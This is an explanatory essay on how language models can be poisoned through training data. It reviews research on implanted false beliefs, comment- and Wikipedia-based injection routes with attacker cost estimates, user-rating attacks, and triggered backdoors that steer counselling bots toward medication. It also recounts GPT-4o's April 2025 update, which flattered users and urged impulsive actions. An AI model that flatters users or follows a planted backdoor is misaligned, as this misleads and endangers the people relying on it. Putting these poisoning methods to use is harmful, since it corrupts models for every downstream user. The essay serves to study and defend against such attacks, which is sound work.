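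The models then played a guessing game. The board showed eight cities, and the model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four. A fixed rule turned its answers into a choice of city. Training on false statements raised the rate of choosing the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The damage was greater than this increase, because a mixture of true and false answers could lead to a third city. Overall accuracy fell in all eight models, in one case by 26 points.

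If believing a claim means using it in reasoning as well as repeating it, many of these models didn't really believe that Berlin was the capital of France. Slocum and colleagues produced much deeper beliefs. The variety of their documents is a likely reason, though differences between the models may also have contributed. When they reduced the variety but kept the number of documents the same, the model's direct answers barely changed, but it used the claim much less in related problems. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar pattern in models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, though it still affected results on a separate test for gender bias.

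Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken some form of legal action against 183 people, but had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, which made up under 2% of the training text, and trained other models on corrected posts or neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

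| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Most of the 15 false answers came from questions that never mentioned arson. Only seven gave the figure of 183, while others gave numbers such as 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Text containing "arrests for arson" produced the false story in well over half of the answers even when it gave the correct count of 24, while text that referred to charges never produced it, even with the inflated count. These results cover a single claim, with three training runs per condition, and the runs varied a lot (5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12).

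Retraining on the truth could also fail to fully correct a model. In one version of the capitals experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. Further training on the true capitals restored the direct answers almost completely, with models preferring the right capital at least 96% of the time. But in the game they scored 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, models kept most of their ability to play the game.

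### Do models learn which sources to trust?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can lead a model to give more weight to reliable sources, as a reader does with a newspaper known to be careful. They gave famous people random aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on statements linking each alias to a person. Every statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and those with the other tag never did.

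In a second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases, and only the tag indicated which were accurate. The model learned more from statements with the tag that had been reliable. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It grew with the size of the model and first became noticeable at about a billion weights.

These results support only tentative conclusions. In the main experiment the tags were perfect signals, unlike any real website, and the effect weakened when the researchers made them less dependable. On one test, the model learned even more from a tag it had never seen before than from the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why.

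Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in more natural text and didn't find it. Rewriting their false documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference to how well the claims took hold. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim plainly mattered much more. The two results are compatible, since a model may learn to discount a source only after its training text has repeatedly shown that source to be wrong. A new forum account has no such record. If models do give weight to a source's record, a falsehood could take hold more easily when it gets into a usually reliable source.

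### Training on text labelled false

Slocum and colleagues tested a more explicit signal, a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was there to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in the absurd claims and had little or no effect on the others. The model could interpret the notices, since it cited the warning when it was simply shown a document and asked whether to trust it.

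Penman measured the effect in Qwen3-8B with warnings before and after each document. One of the false claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. After training, the models identified the claims as fictional in about 9% of answers, averaged over four sets of documents. Without any warnings the figure was about 15%, so the warnings seem not to have helped. Penman then added a separate module that alters the weight updates during training, which raised the figure to roughly 91%. Someone has to decide in advance which documents the module should treat as fiction, so it wouldn't help with poison that nobody has spotted.

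Penman suggests that the warning may be too short compared with the document. A related explanation may be that the loss still depends on how well the model predicts every word of the document after the warning, and the model can predict those words better if it has learned the claim. In principle, it could learn that the claim appears only in documents with warnings, as it could learn that the date 1913 appears only in one forum. But in the forum example, a model that repeated 1913 everywhere did worse at predicting newspapers with the right date. In these experiments, little or nothing in the new training text outside the labelled documents contradicted the claim.

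One kind of label did work. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on dialogues with an instruction that labeled the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. They think the training mostly affected the model's role-playing, not its ordinary answers.

Fact-checking pages also end up in training text, so a page that repeats a rumour at length under the heading "False" might help to teach the rumour to a model. Pages that say what actually happened are probably safer, judging by the bushfire experiment, where the corrected posts led to only three false answers in 36. None of these studies compared the two kinds of page directly.

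## How public comments and web pages reach training data

In the experiments on implanted beliefs, researchers put the false documents into the training text themselves. Someone who posts the wrong opening date for the Tarnwick bridge under a newspaper article can't do that, and most comments probably never reach a training corpus. For a comment to get there, a crawler has to copy the page, the software that converts the page to plain text has to keep the comment, and the resulting text has to pass the developer's filters.

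### The odds for a single comment

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of each step by which a public comment reaches training data, then multiplies the probabilities. It assumes an attacker who uses software to post comments on many sites but has no access to any AI company's systems and doesn't know which pages a developer will collect.

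The researchers began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in several open training corpora. Of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, 3.4% had a comment system. Posting poison on live sites could have harmed people, so the researchers worked on saved copies. They replaced real comments with their own questions and answers, which averaged about 38 words. They then ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, an open corpus.

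The text extractor, which discards menus and similar page elements, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules on features such as length and repetition removed most pages, a language check removed those not in English, and a classifier removed those it scored as low quality. Only 5.5% of pages passed all three filters. The table applies these rates to a million crawled pages, assuming the attacker comments wherever possible.

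| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | – | 1,000,000 |
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the language check | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

In one line:

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

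The attacker must therefore try about n/0.0013 pages to get n comments into the corpus, or roughly 190,000 pages for 250 comments. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents could train a backdoor into models of different sizes. Training a model to repeat a false claim may take more documents.

The 190,000 figure overstates the work, because about 97% of those pages have nowhere to comment. Without the factor that accounts for those pages, the calculation is 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 posted comments. A program could easily produce that many, though it would be a lot of typing for one person.

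Other obstacles would make the attack harder. Graf and colleagues looked for comment systems in the saved code of each page, so they couldn't tell whether a site had a spam filter or a moderator who deleted junk comments. In a separate, larger count of pages with comment systems, only 23% let people post without an account. The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already copied, whereas a real attacker would have to wait for the crawler to return, which it might not do.

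Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker would have to reach every page with a comment system to affect that many documents, so the figure is better read as a measure of how much of the web strangers can write on than as a forecast of what a campaign would achieve.

### How much depends on the pipeline

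All the survival rates come from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Published pipelines also vary in how they treat comments. *Matina* (2025) describes a Persian corpus of 73 billion tokens, built with an extraction step that helped exclude comments and advertisements. *UltraX* (2026) uses a language model to clean each page, with instructions to remove the headers of comment sections but keep content when in doubt. A false date in a comment might well survive this cleaning, and removing the header would remove one sign that a reader wrote it.

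A comment's wording seems to have little effect on whether it survives filtering. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments containing false claims and revise them over several rounds, using feedback on which comments had survived. Survival did not rise significantly, probably because the filters score each page as a whole and a few dozen words barely change the score. An attacker therefore gains little from clever wording, but almost any comment will pass if the page it appears on looks honest. One comment that passed every check claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

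Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into better prose before training on it. To test whether this removes poison, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. The paraphrasing removed most of the artificial text, leaving strings of random characters in 1.2% of documents and the trigger phrase for a backdoor in 6.7%. But claims that one company or product was better than its rival, written in ordinary sentences, survived in 65.3%.

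A rewriting model discards odd surface features but preserves meaning, so it tends to keep falsehoods such as a wrong date. Rewriting could even help the attacker slightly by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopedic prose, though this experiment did not test whether a model then learned the claim more readily.

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements don't work as a route into training data, although anyone with some money can use them to place text on thousands of sites without asking the owners. When a crawler like Common Crawl's copies a page, it gets an empty slot and a script that fetches the advertisement only when a reader's browser runs it. Among more than a million advertising slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement.

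Some crawlers do run the scripts. On 10,000 pages collected that way, most ad slots were filled, but usually with a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. About 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, all of it Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, with nothing written by an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own content and which could presumably get through like any other article.

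### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Earlier research looked for ways to guarantee that an attacker's content would enter training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) observed that hundreds of studies had assumed an attacker could alter the training data, but hardly any had examined how. The paper identified two ways to do it.

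One attack exploits datasets that are published only as lists of web addresses. Each user downloads the material from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was published. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. They bought some of the domains, returned error messages rather than poisoned content, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with.

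These datasets held images with captions, and the buyer of a domain could change only the image, so the attack matters more for image models than for what a chatbot says about a subject such as bridges. Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

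The other attack targeted text from Wikipedia, which asks developers not to crawl the live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of every article. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot captures a false edit first, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make an edit just before one was taken. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit histories to estimate that false edits could have got into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the Wikipedias they examined were easier targets than the English one. Models for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

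Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each file, and the most popular downloading tool can reject files that no longer match. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Checking hashes can also reject harmless images, because websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their originals exactly.

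Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release so that later corrections could be added. By their figures, editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. They reported the weakness to researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the researchers acknowledged it.

### What opponents of AI have done

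Graf and Carlini and their colleagues describe what an attacker could do. The best evidence of what people have actually tried is in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). *Anti-AI in the Wild* analyzes 931,640 posts, made between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, from 25 Reddit communities that support, oppose, debate or generally discuss AI. A language model, checked against human coders, identified 3,312 posts about concrete action against AI. Only 151 of these, or 4.6%, concerned data poisoning.

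An "action" here could be a post that only discussed a tool or asked how to use it, so the number of people who have poisoned anything is probably even smaller. But the keyword search also missed many actions that named no tool. Zhang and colleagues counted most posts about Nightshade, a program that alters pictures to corrupt image generators, as "image cloaking". Counting those posts as poisoning would raise its share a good deal, but not the share for the kind of poisoning that affects chatbots.

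Most of the poisoning posts that named a tool were about Poison Fountain, a web service that generates faulty code and text. Website owners can set up their servers to send its output to AI companies' crawlers. On the project's website, quoted by Futurism in January 2026, its makers agree with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". They write that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that regulation could no longer stop a technology already spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons". The insider also said that the project's members work for major American AI companies, but nobody seems to have confirmed this.

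Zhang and colleagues conclude that poisoning by opponents of AI depends on a few developers who run a shared service, while most of the others promote it, discuss it or doubt it. In one project, the developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit community and nearly a quarter of the comments. Between February and June 2026, the developer also announced 11 new versions of the project's generator, each of which took effect on every participating website without the owners doing anything.

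(Another Reddit community, r/poisonai, invents news for models to absorb, as Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reported.)

Poison Fountain also differs from an attempt to make chatbots say 1913, because it is meant to make models worse in general and generates new material at every request. Three annotators checked 322 of its documents and found at least one defect in 68% of them, such as code with its logic reversed or a match report about the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist. These errors are scattered, and Krestnikov's small models were harmed less by scattered errors than by one consistent false rule. So even if much of this output entered a corpus, it wouldn't necessarily teach a model any particular falsehood.

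### How far the output of these tools has travelled

Some of this generated text has reached Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated text, and found output from three of them in the crawls of January to June 2026. Only 14 of the 564 distinct documents they counted came from Poison Fountain. Most came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, and the rest came from a similar home-made maze. The tools' developers ran all three sites. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in Common Crawl.

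Pages in Common Crawl do not necessarily enter a training corpus. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, and found one page of Nepenthes nonsense, which described the Red Sox playing against the Dutch. FineWeb then included crawls only up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so the search could not have found any Poison Fountain text.

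They also ran fresh output from Poison Fountain through copies of four public curation pipelines. The code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, compared with 95.0% of real files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Defects were about as common after filtering (65.2% of the audited programs) as before it (66.5%). The filters check whether a program looks like a proper program but don't test whether it works.

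This is the study's most striking number, but that pipeline collects code from public repositories, not from web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty programs to a repository. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the faulty code, so they can't say what harm it would do.

Ordinary text had a much more uneven time:

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text that survives | Unfiltered Common Crawl pages that survive |
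|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The comparison with ordinary pages overstates how well the poisoned text survives filtering, because most of the crawl isn't in English and these pipelines keep only English. The filters rejected poisoned text mostly for its format, which resembles technical documentation, and FineWeb's filters rejected even more of the real documentation. None of the pipelines removed a document because it was wrong. A classifier that rates web pages for educational value scored Poison Fountain's text slightly above typical FineWeb text.

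Reddit users had been arguing about whether the tools' output would pass the filters. Among 43 threads with testable claims about the output, users in 11 asserted that it would pass, and users in 16 expected the filters to catch it. Both sides were partly right, because the result depends largely on the pipeline and on whether the output is code or prose.

### Harm to bystanders

Poisoning a public corpus affects everyone who uses models trained on it, including people who have no part in the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) raised this objection about hospitals, banks and government agencies. Their models often learn from narrower data with fewer security checks, so a planted error might do more damage there than in ChatGPT. Its examples were a medical assistant that gives bad advice about a single condition and banking software with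 a hidden flaw.

Three academics at Monash University, writing in Stuff (2026), compared poisoning to older forms of sabotage in labour disputes. They argued that it may count as ethical civil disobedience when companies, with the state's approval, infringe people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. They added that poisoning may be illegal under American or British computer-misuse laws, and conceded that people trust chatbots too much. If a poisoned model gets worse and its users keep believing it, the protest adds to the harm it was meant to oppose.

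I doubt that comparison with labour sabotage survives the technical evidence very well.

Poisoned text in Common Crawl reaches every developer who uses the archive, whereas salt in a hotel's sugar bowls, an example from Graf and colleagues, hurts only that hotel's business. The biggest companies can probably best afford to filter the poisoned text out. Graf and colleagues expect open projects to be easier targets because those projects publish their sources and filtering tools. They also worry about models for less widely spoken languages, where a campaign could more easily saturate the available text.

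### Defences along the route

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers either strip comments from a page before extraction or filter them separately. This would deal with the false date under the newspaper article, but it would do less about the same date on a local-history forum, where users wrote the whole page. Stripping comments would also remove useful ones, such as the one from the reader who said that the bridge opened in 1931.

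A gentler measure is to record where each passage came from and who could have written it. A developer could then give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Zhang and colleagues add that developers could monitor what activists disclose. They traced the output of three sites to Common Crawl, and Reddit users had named all three. But monitoring finds only people who talk about what they are doing. Two other sites, run by the developer of a tarpit named Iocaine, had contributed 4,353 distinct documents to Common Crawl, and no post in the Reddit data mentioned either site.

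Carlini and colleagues considered trusting material only if it appears on many different websites. This works against a lone vandal, but a coordinated group can post the same false claim on many sites. The rule could also exclude obscure true facts that appear on only one site.

Developers could also compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat pages with new user-submitted text as riskier, but ordinary forums change all the time. Looking for the same unusual claim appearing on many unrelated pages between two crawls might be more useful, although a popular news story would produce that pattern too. Graf and colleagues proposed their measures without testing them, so it isn't known how much poisoned text they would catch or how much good text they would discard.

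Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether the content is correct, which would address the problem more directly. This is at least partly practical for code, because a developer can run a program and see whether the functions it calls exist. Prose is harder to check. When Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators, the models agreed only weakly to moderately with the humans about which documents were defective. A checker that has read nothing else about Tarnwick also cannot tell whether 1913 or 1931 is the correct year.

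Website owners can act before AI companies collect the comments, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and removing repetitive comments. They already have a reason to do this, since readers dislike spam. In Graf and colleagues' larger count, 85% of the pages with comment systems used the publishing software WordPress, so a change to its default settings could block many poisoned comments without any action by AI companies.

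## How users' ratings and conversations can plant a false claim

A rating goes directly to the company that trains the model, so it skips the crawler and the filters that keep most forum comments out of training data. The user has less control, though, because a rating can only approve or reject something the model has already written. Each rating is also one of a great many. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) give these limits as reasons why developers have considered training on ratings low-risk, along with the belief that preference tuning affects a model's manner more than its knowledge. Their experiments show that ratings can change a small model's answers about facts, but they are much weaker evidence that one person could do this to ChatGPT.

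### What a thumbs up does to the weights

When people have compared pairs of answers, the developer can train a separate "reward model" to predict their choices and use its scores to train the chatbot. The developer can instead train the chatbot directly on the pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO).

A user who gives a thumbs rating normally judges a single answer rather than comparing two. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for this kind of data, Kahneman-Tversky optimization. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and feel losses more strongly.

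KTO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the training. For each rated answer, it compares the probability that the two versions give to that answer:

r = log(probability now / probability before)

At the start of training r is 0. It becomes positive if the answer grows more likely and negative if it grows less likely. The loss for each answer, in the form that Hillel and colleagues used, is

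thumbs up: loss = 1 − σ(β(r − z))

thumbs down: loss = 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Raising r reduces the loss on an approved answer, so training makes that answer more likely. The signs are reversed for a rejected answer, so training makes it less likely.

The reference point, z, measures how far the model's answers in general have drifted from those of the frozen copy. If training made an approved answer more likely through a crude change that also affected everything else, z would rise too and the loss would hardly fall. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes the approved answers. Computing z exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing questions with answers to other questions.

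The constant β controls how soon further changes in r stop mattering. Hillel and colleagues set it to 0.1, a common choice.

The full formula also gives thumbs up and thumbs down separate weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving more weight to whichever is scarcer. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, each thumbs up would count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs down. This helps a developer with lopsided data, but it also gives a dishonest thumbs up more influence when honest ones are rare.

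In KTO, a rating has little effect if the answer is very hard or very easy to learn. Its effect on the weights is proportional to the slope of σ, which is greatest where r equals z. With β at 0.1, the slope is about 38 times smaller when r and z differ by 50, which can happen with a long answer because r adds up over all its words. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage because, if an approved answer has become extremely unlikely, the rating may be a mistake and it is better not to learn from it.

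This feature probably wouldn't do much against a false date. Training starts with r and z both at 0, where a rating has its greatest effect. Only other feedback against "1913" could make it extremely unlikely, and few people rate answers about small bridges.

### When users disagree

The majority usually gets its way, and the arithmetic is simplest for DPO. Suppose a share p of the people who compare the answers "1913" and "1931" prefer 1913. If the model fits their choices perfectly, then

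odds of 1913 after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If a model initially assigns the false date, 1913, a probability of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. With β at 0.1, training on ratings that favor 1913 60% of the time multiplies those odds by about 58, which makes the false date about three times as likely as the true one. If the odds had started at 1 to 100, the true date would still be more likely.

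Ethayarajh and colleagues treat the second case as a flaw in DPO, because the model continues to favour the minority's answer. They prove that a KTO update, with equal weights for approval and disapproval, always moves the model towards the majority's answer. That is an improvement if the disagreement is honest. But only the people who rate that particular answer count, so an organised group could easily be the majority on an obscure question. In that case, it would be better for the model to keep its original answer.

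### Planting a claim with ratings alone

In the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, a user gets the model to sometimes give a false answer and otherwise give an ordinary one. The user then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the ordinary ones. The attack needs a mixture because the user can only rate answers that appear, and upvotes can't make a false answer more likely if the model already gives it every time.

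The false answer was not difficult to get. According to a conference poster by the same researchers, GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time. GPT-5 is far stronger than the two models in the study, and the researchers used it only for this check. The two smaller models, each with about 7 billion weights, gave the false answer 47% and 68% of the time.

For the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues made up an animal and assembled 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 10% of them, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of ordinary questions with rated answers. The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, one of the two smaller models, on these answers, and then asked it to choose between the false description of the animal and an ordinary answer.

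The model chose the false description 5% of the time before the training and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. In a comparison run, the researchers skipped the conversations and wrote the false answers directly into the training data, which raised the figure to 97%. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model new "facts" as well as a new style, at least when someone controls the answers. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in the comparison run (63.2% before, 62.9% after).

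The scores of 51% to 65% are modest, because a model that guessed between two options would score 50%. The ratings took the model from nearly always rejecting the claim to accepting it about half the time. The poster reports a clearer result for false financial news, which the model chose 86.7% of the time.

Open questions, which the model has to answer in its own words, are closer to what people ask a chatbot. The attack mostly failed on these questions. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the model did not pick up the planted facts. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false claim in only 16% of its answers. The poster reports lower figures, 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the false news. When the researchers had direct access to the data, the rate was 93%.

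The model will pick the false claim from a list but seldom volunteers it, which falls well short of believing it. The setting in which the model learned the claim may explain much of this gap. The attacker's ratings reward the false answer in a rather odd conversation, and the model can learn to give it there without giving it elsewhere.

### What ordinary feedback did to the attack

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary feedback mixed with the poisoned ratings. Most of their runs used between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, of which 10%, 30% or 40% were poisoned. They report in their poster that the strength of the attack depended on the number of poisoned ratings, and that adding ordinary feedback didn't weaken it. Ordinary feedback even seemed to help the model apply the false claim more widely.

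Few of the ordinary ratings can have concerned the invented animal, so most of them would not have counteracted the attacker's. A thumbs up for a good pasta recipe, for example, does not contradict a false description of wildlife. The result might have been quite different if other users had rated correct answers to the same question.

The main results don't demonstrate the claim in the paper's discussion that the attack is effective when ordinary feedback is "orders of magnitude larger" than the poisoned feedback. At a poisoned share of 10%, there are nine ordinary ratings for each dishonest one, which is less than one order of magnitude.

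The training method mattered much more. *LLM Hypnosis* reports, in the abstract of its version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that the effects persist under DPO. But they were much smaller than under KTO. The model gave the false answer to 11% of two-choice questions and 5% of open ones. It's hard to tell whether DPO is safer. Hillel and colleagues matched the settings of the two methods as closely as they could, which may have favoured one of them, because Ethayarajh and colleagues had found that KTO works best at a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's.

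### Could one person do this to a large chatbot?

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand of them rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would receive 500,000 ratings a week. An attacker who added 200 ratings, the number in the main experiment, would supply 0.04% of the total. The attacker would need to add about 56,000 to supply 10%.

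Which of these numbers is relevant depends on whether the count or the share of poisoned ratings matters more. Hillel and colleagues think the count does, but they tested this with thousands of examples, not hundreds of thousands. A large company would presumably use only some of the ratings it received, so most of the 200 might never reach the model.

The tests were also narrow, covering only two invented animals, four false news stories and one insecure coding habit. The coding habit is probably the most worrying case, because a few hundred dishonest ratings were enough to shift the model's code, and someone who asks for a program may not read it closely. The invented animals were easy targets in one respect, since nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted the false claims about them. The news stories concerned real companies and institutions, but the model would have had no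 way to verify whether a recent event had happened.

Hillel and colleagues told the major providers about the attack and acknowledge that companies may already have filters that stop it. People outside those companies can't easily check whether they do. Users can't write the model's answers themselves, but the study shows that this protects the model less than it seems to, because a user can still have considerable influence over what the model writes.

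### Attackers who control more of the data

In earlier studies, the attacker had more power. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker was an annotator who ranked answers for the developer and swapped some of the rankings. The aim was to make the model's answers longer, which raises the company's computing costs, rather than to plant a false claim. The attack worked without harming the model's safety training, and the attacker could also tie the long answers to a trigger word.

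In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested an attack closer to propaganda. They assumed an attacker could rewrite some of the preferred answers in a training set, and poisoned 3% of the preference data to try to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration whenever a particular trigger appeared. They then measured how much more often each poisoned model mentioned the subject than a clean model did.

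The results varied widely among the 21 models. Averaged over the four subjects, the increase was 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. The increase also varied by subject within a single model. The method raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Trump by 86 points but its mentions of Tesla by fewer than 6. A model's size did not reliably predict how vulnerable it was. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights was much easier to poison than the version with 13 billion, while in the Qwen 2.5 family the largest model was among the easiest.

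So Zephyr-7B's small size is not a strong reason to dismiss *LLM Hypnosis*, but no one can safely apply its percentages to another model. An attacker would also have trouble predicting the outcome. Fu and colleagues did find that the effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoned share. However, they were studying backdoors, and getting a model to mention a name is a smaller achievement than getting it to assert a falsehood.

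### Two contributors who write both sides of a conversation

Developers can also use conversations as fine-tuning examples for the model to imitate. An ordinary user writes only one side of such a conversation. If the developer trains the model to predict only the assistant's replies, a false date in the user's message has little effect unless the model repeats it.

Some developers, though, collect dialogues between two people, one of whom plays the expert. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) consider what happens if both people are working together to poison the data. In their example, a counselling chatbot, one plays the person seeking help and the other plays the counsellor. They write dialogues that look normal but always steer towards medication after a certain phrase. The developer then chooses some of these dialogues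 for fine-tuning without knowing that the two are colluding.

The researchers had a language model help write the poisoned dialogues, with no real contributors taking part. They added 100 to 500 of these to two Chinese counselling collections, one of 4,759 dialogues and the other of 2,382, and then fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The models recommended a named drug immediately after the phrase in 8% to 19% of test conversations with 100 poisoned dialogues, and in 82% to 92% with 500. They hardly ever did so without the phrase.

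Xia and colleagues put the poisoned share for this attack below 0.6%. That figure is accurate, but it counts individual replies, and only one reply in each poisoned dialogue was malicious. The 500 poisoned dialogues made up about 10% of all dialogues in one training set and 17% in the other. Two people would have to write a substantial part of the collection, with one of them passing as a counsellor. That might be possible in a small specialist project but would be much harder in a large company's fine-tuning data.

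A longer test also shows why poisoned models need to be compared with clean ones. The poisoned models continued each conversation with a simulated user for 15 exchanges. When the training data included 500 poisoned dialogues, 75% to 93% of the models' replies steered towards assessment or treatment, including ordinary counselling. But when clean models were given the same conversations up to each point, 43% to 67% of their replies did too. The poisoning accounted for 8 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection, and this difference mostly shrank as the conversation went on. Once a conversation has turned to treatment, a clean model tends to continue with it.

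Like the attacks in *PoisonBench*, this one needs a trigger. It also changes the advice a model gives, not its answer to a factual question. In a further test with tutoring dialogues, however, the poisoned model endorsed a student's wrong solution in 75 of 76 mathematics problems when the trigger phrase was present, which is closer to asserting a falsehood.

### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

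The best evidence that ratings can change a chatbot in public use comes from an episode with no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. The updated model also reinforced users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly explains how the company uses ratings in training. Several reward signals score each answer the model writes during training, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

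OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings probably amplified the problem. But the ratings were probably only one of several causes, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI didn't say how much weight the ratings received.

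OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. In one, a small number of users tried the new model and liked it, judging by their thumbs up and thumbs down, among other measures. This result was not very reassuring, because the training had just rewarded the model for earning approval and the test partly measured the same thing. Some of OpenAI's own expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

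By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to

- add tests for flattery to its release process, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release
- give more weight to its testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good
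- try some updates first with volunteers who want to give feedback
- change how it collects and uses ratings, so that long-term satisfaction counts for more than an immediate reaction.

Nobody planted a fact in this case, and the ratings changed the model's manner more than its knowledge. But a model whose training rewarded agreement is more likely to confirm that the Tarnwick bridge opened in 1913 if the user already thinks so.

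The episode also illustrates that errors in large numbers of ratings cancel out only if they point in different directions. Millions of users with the same mild weakness for praise can have an effect that none of them intended. An organised group would be trying to create the same kind of agreement on purpose, but this would be harder because the group would have to supply all the agreement itself.

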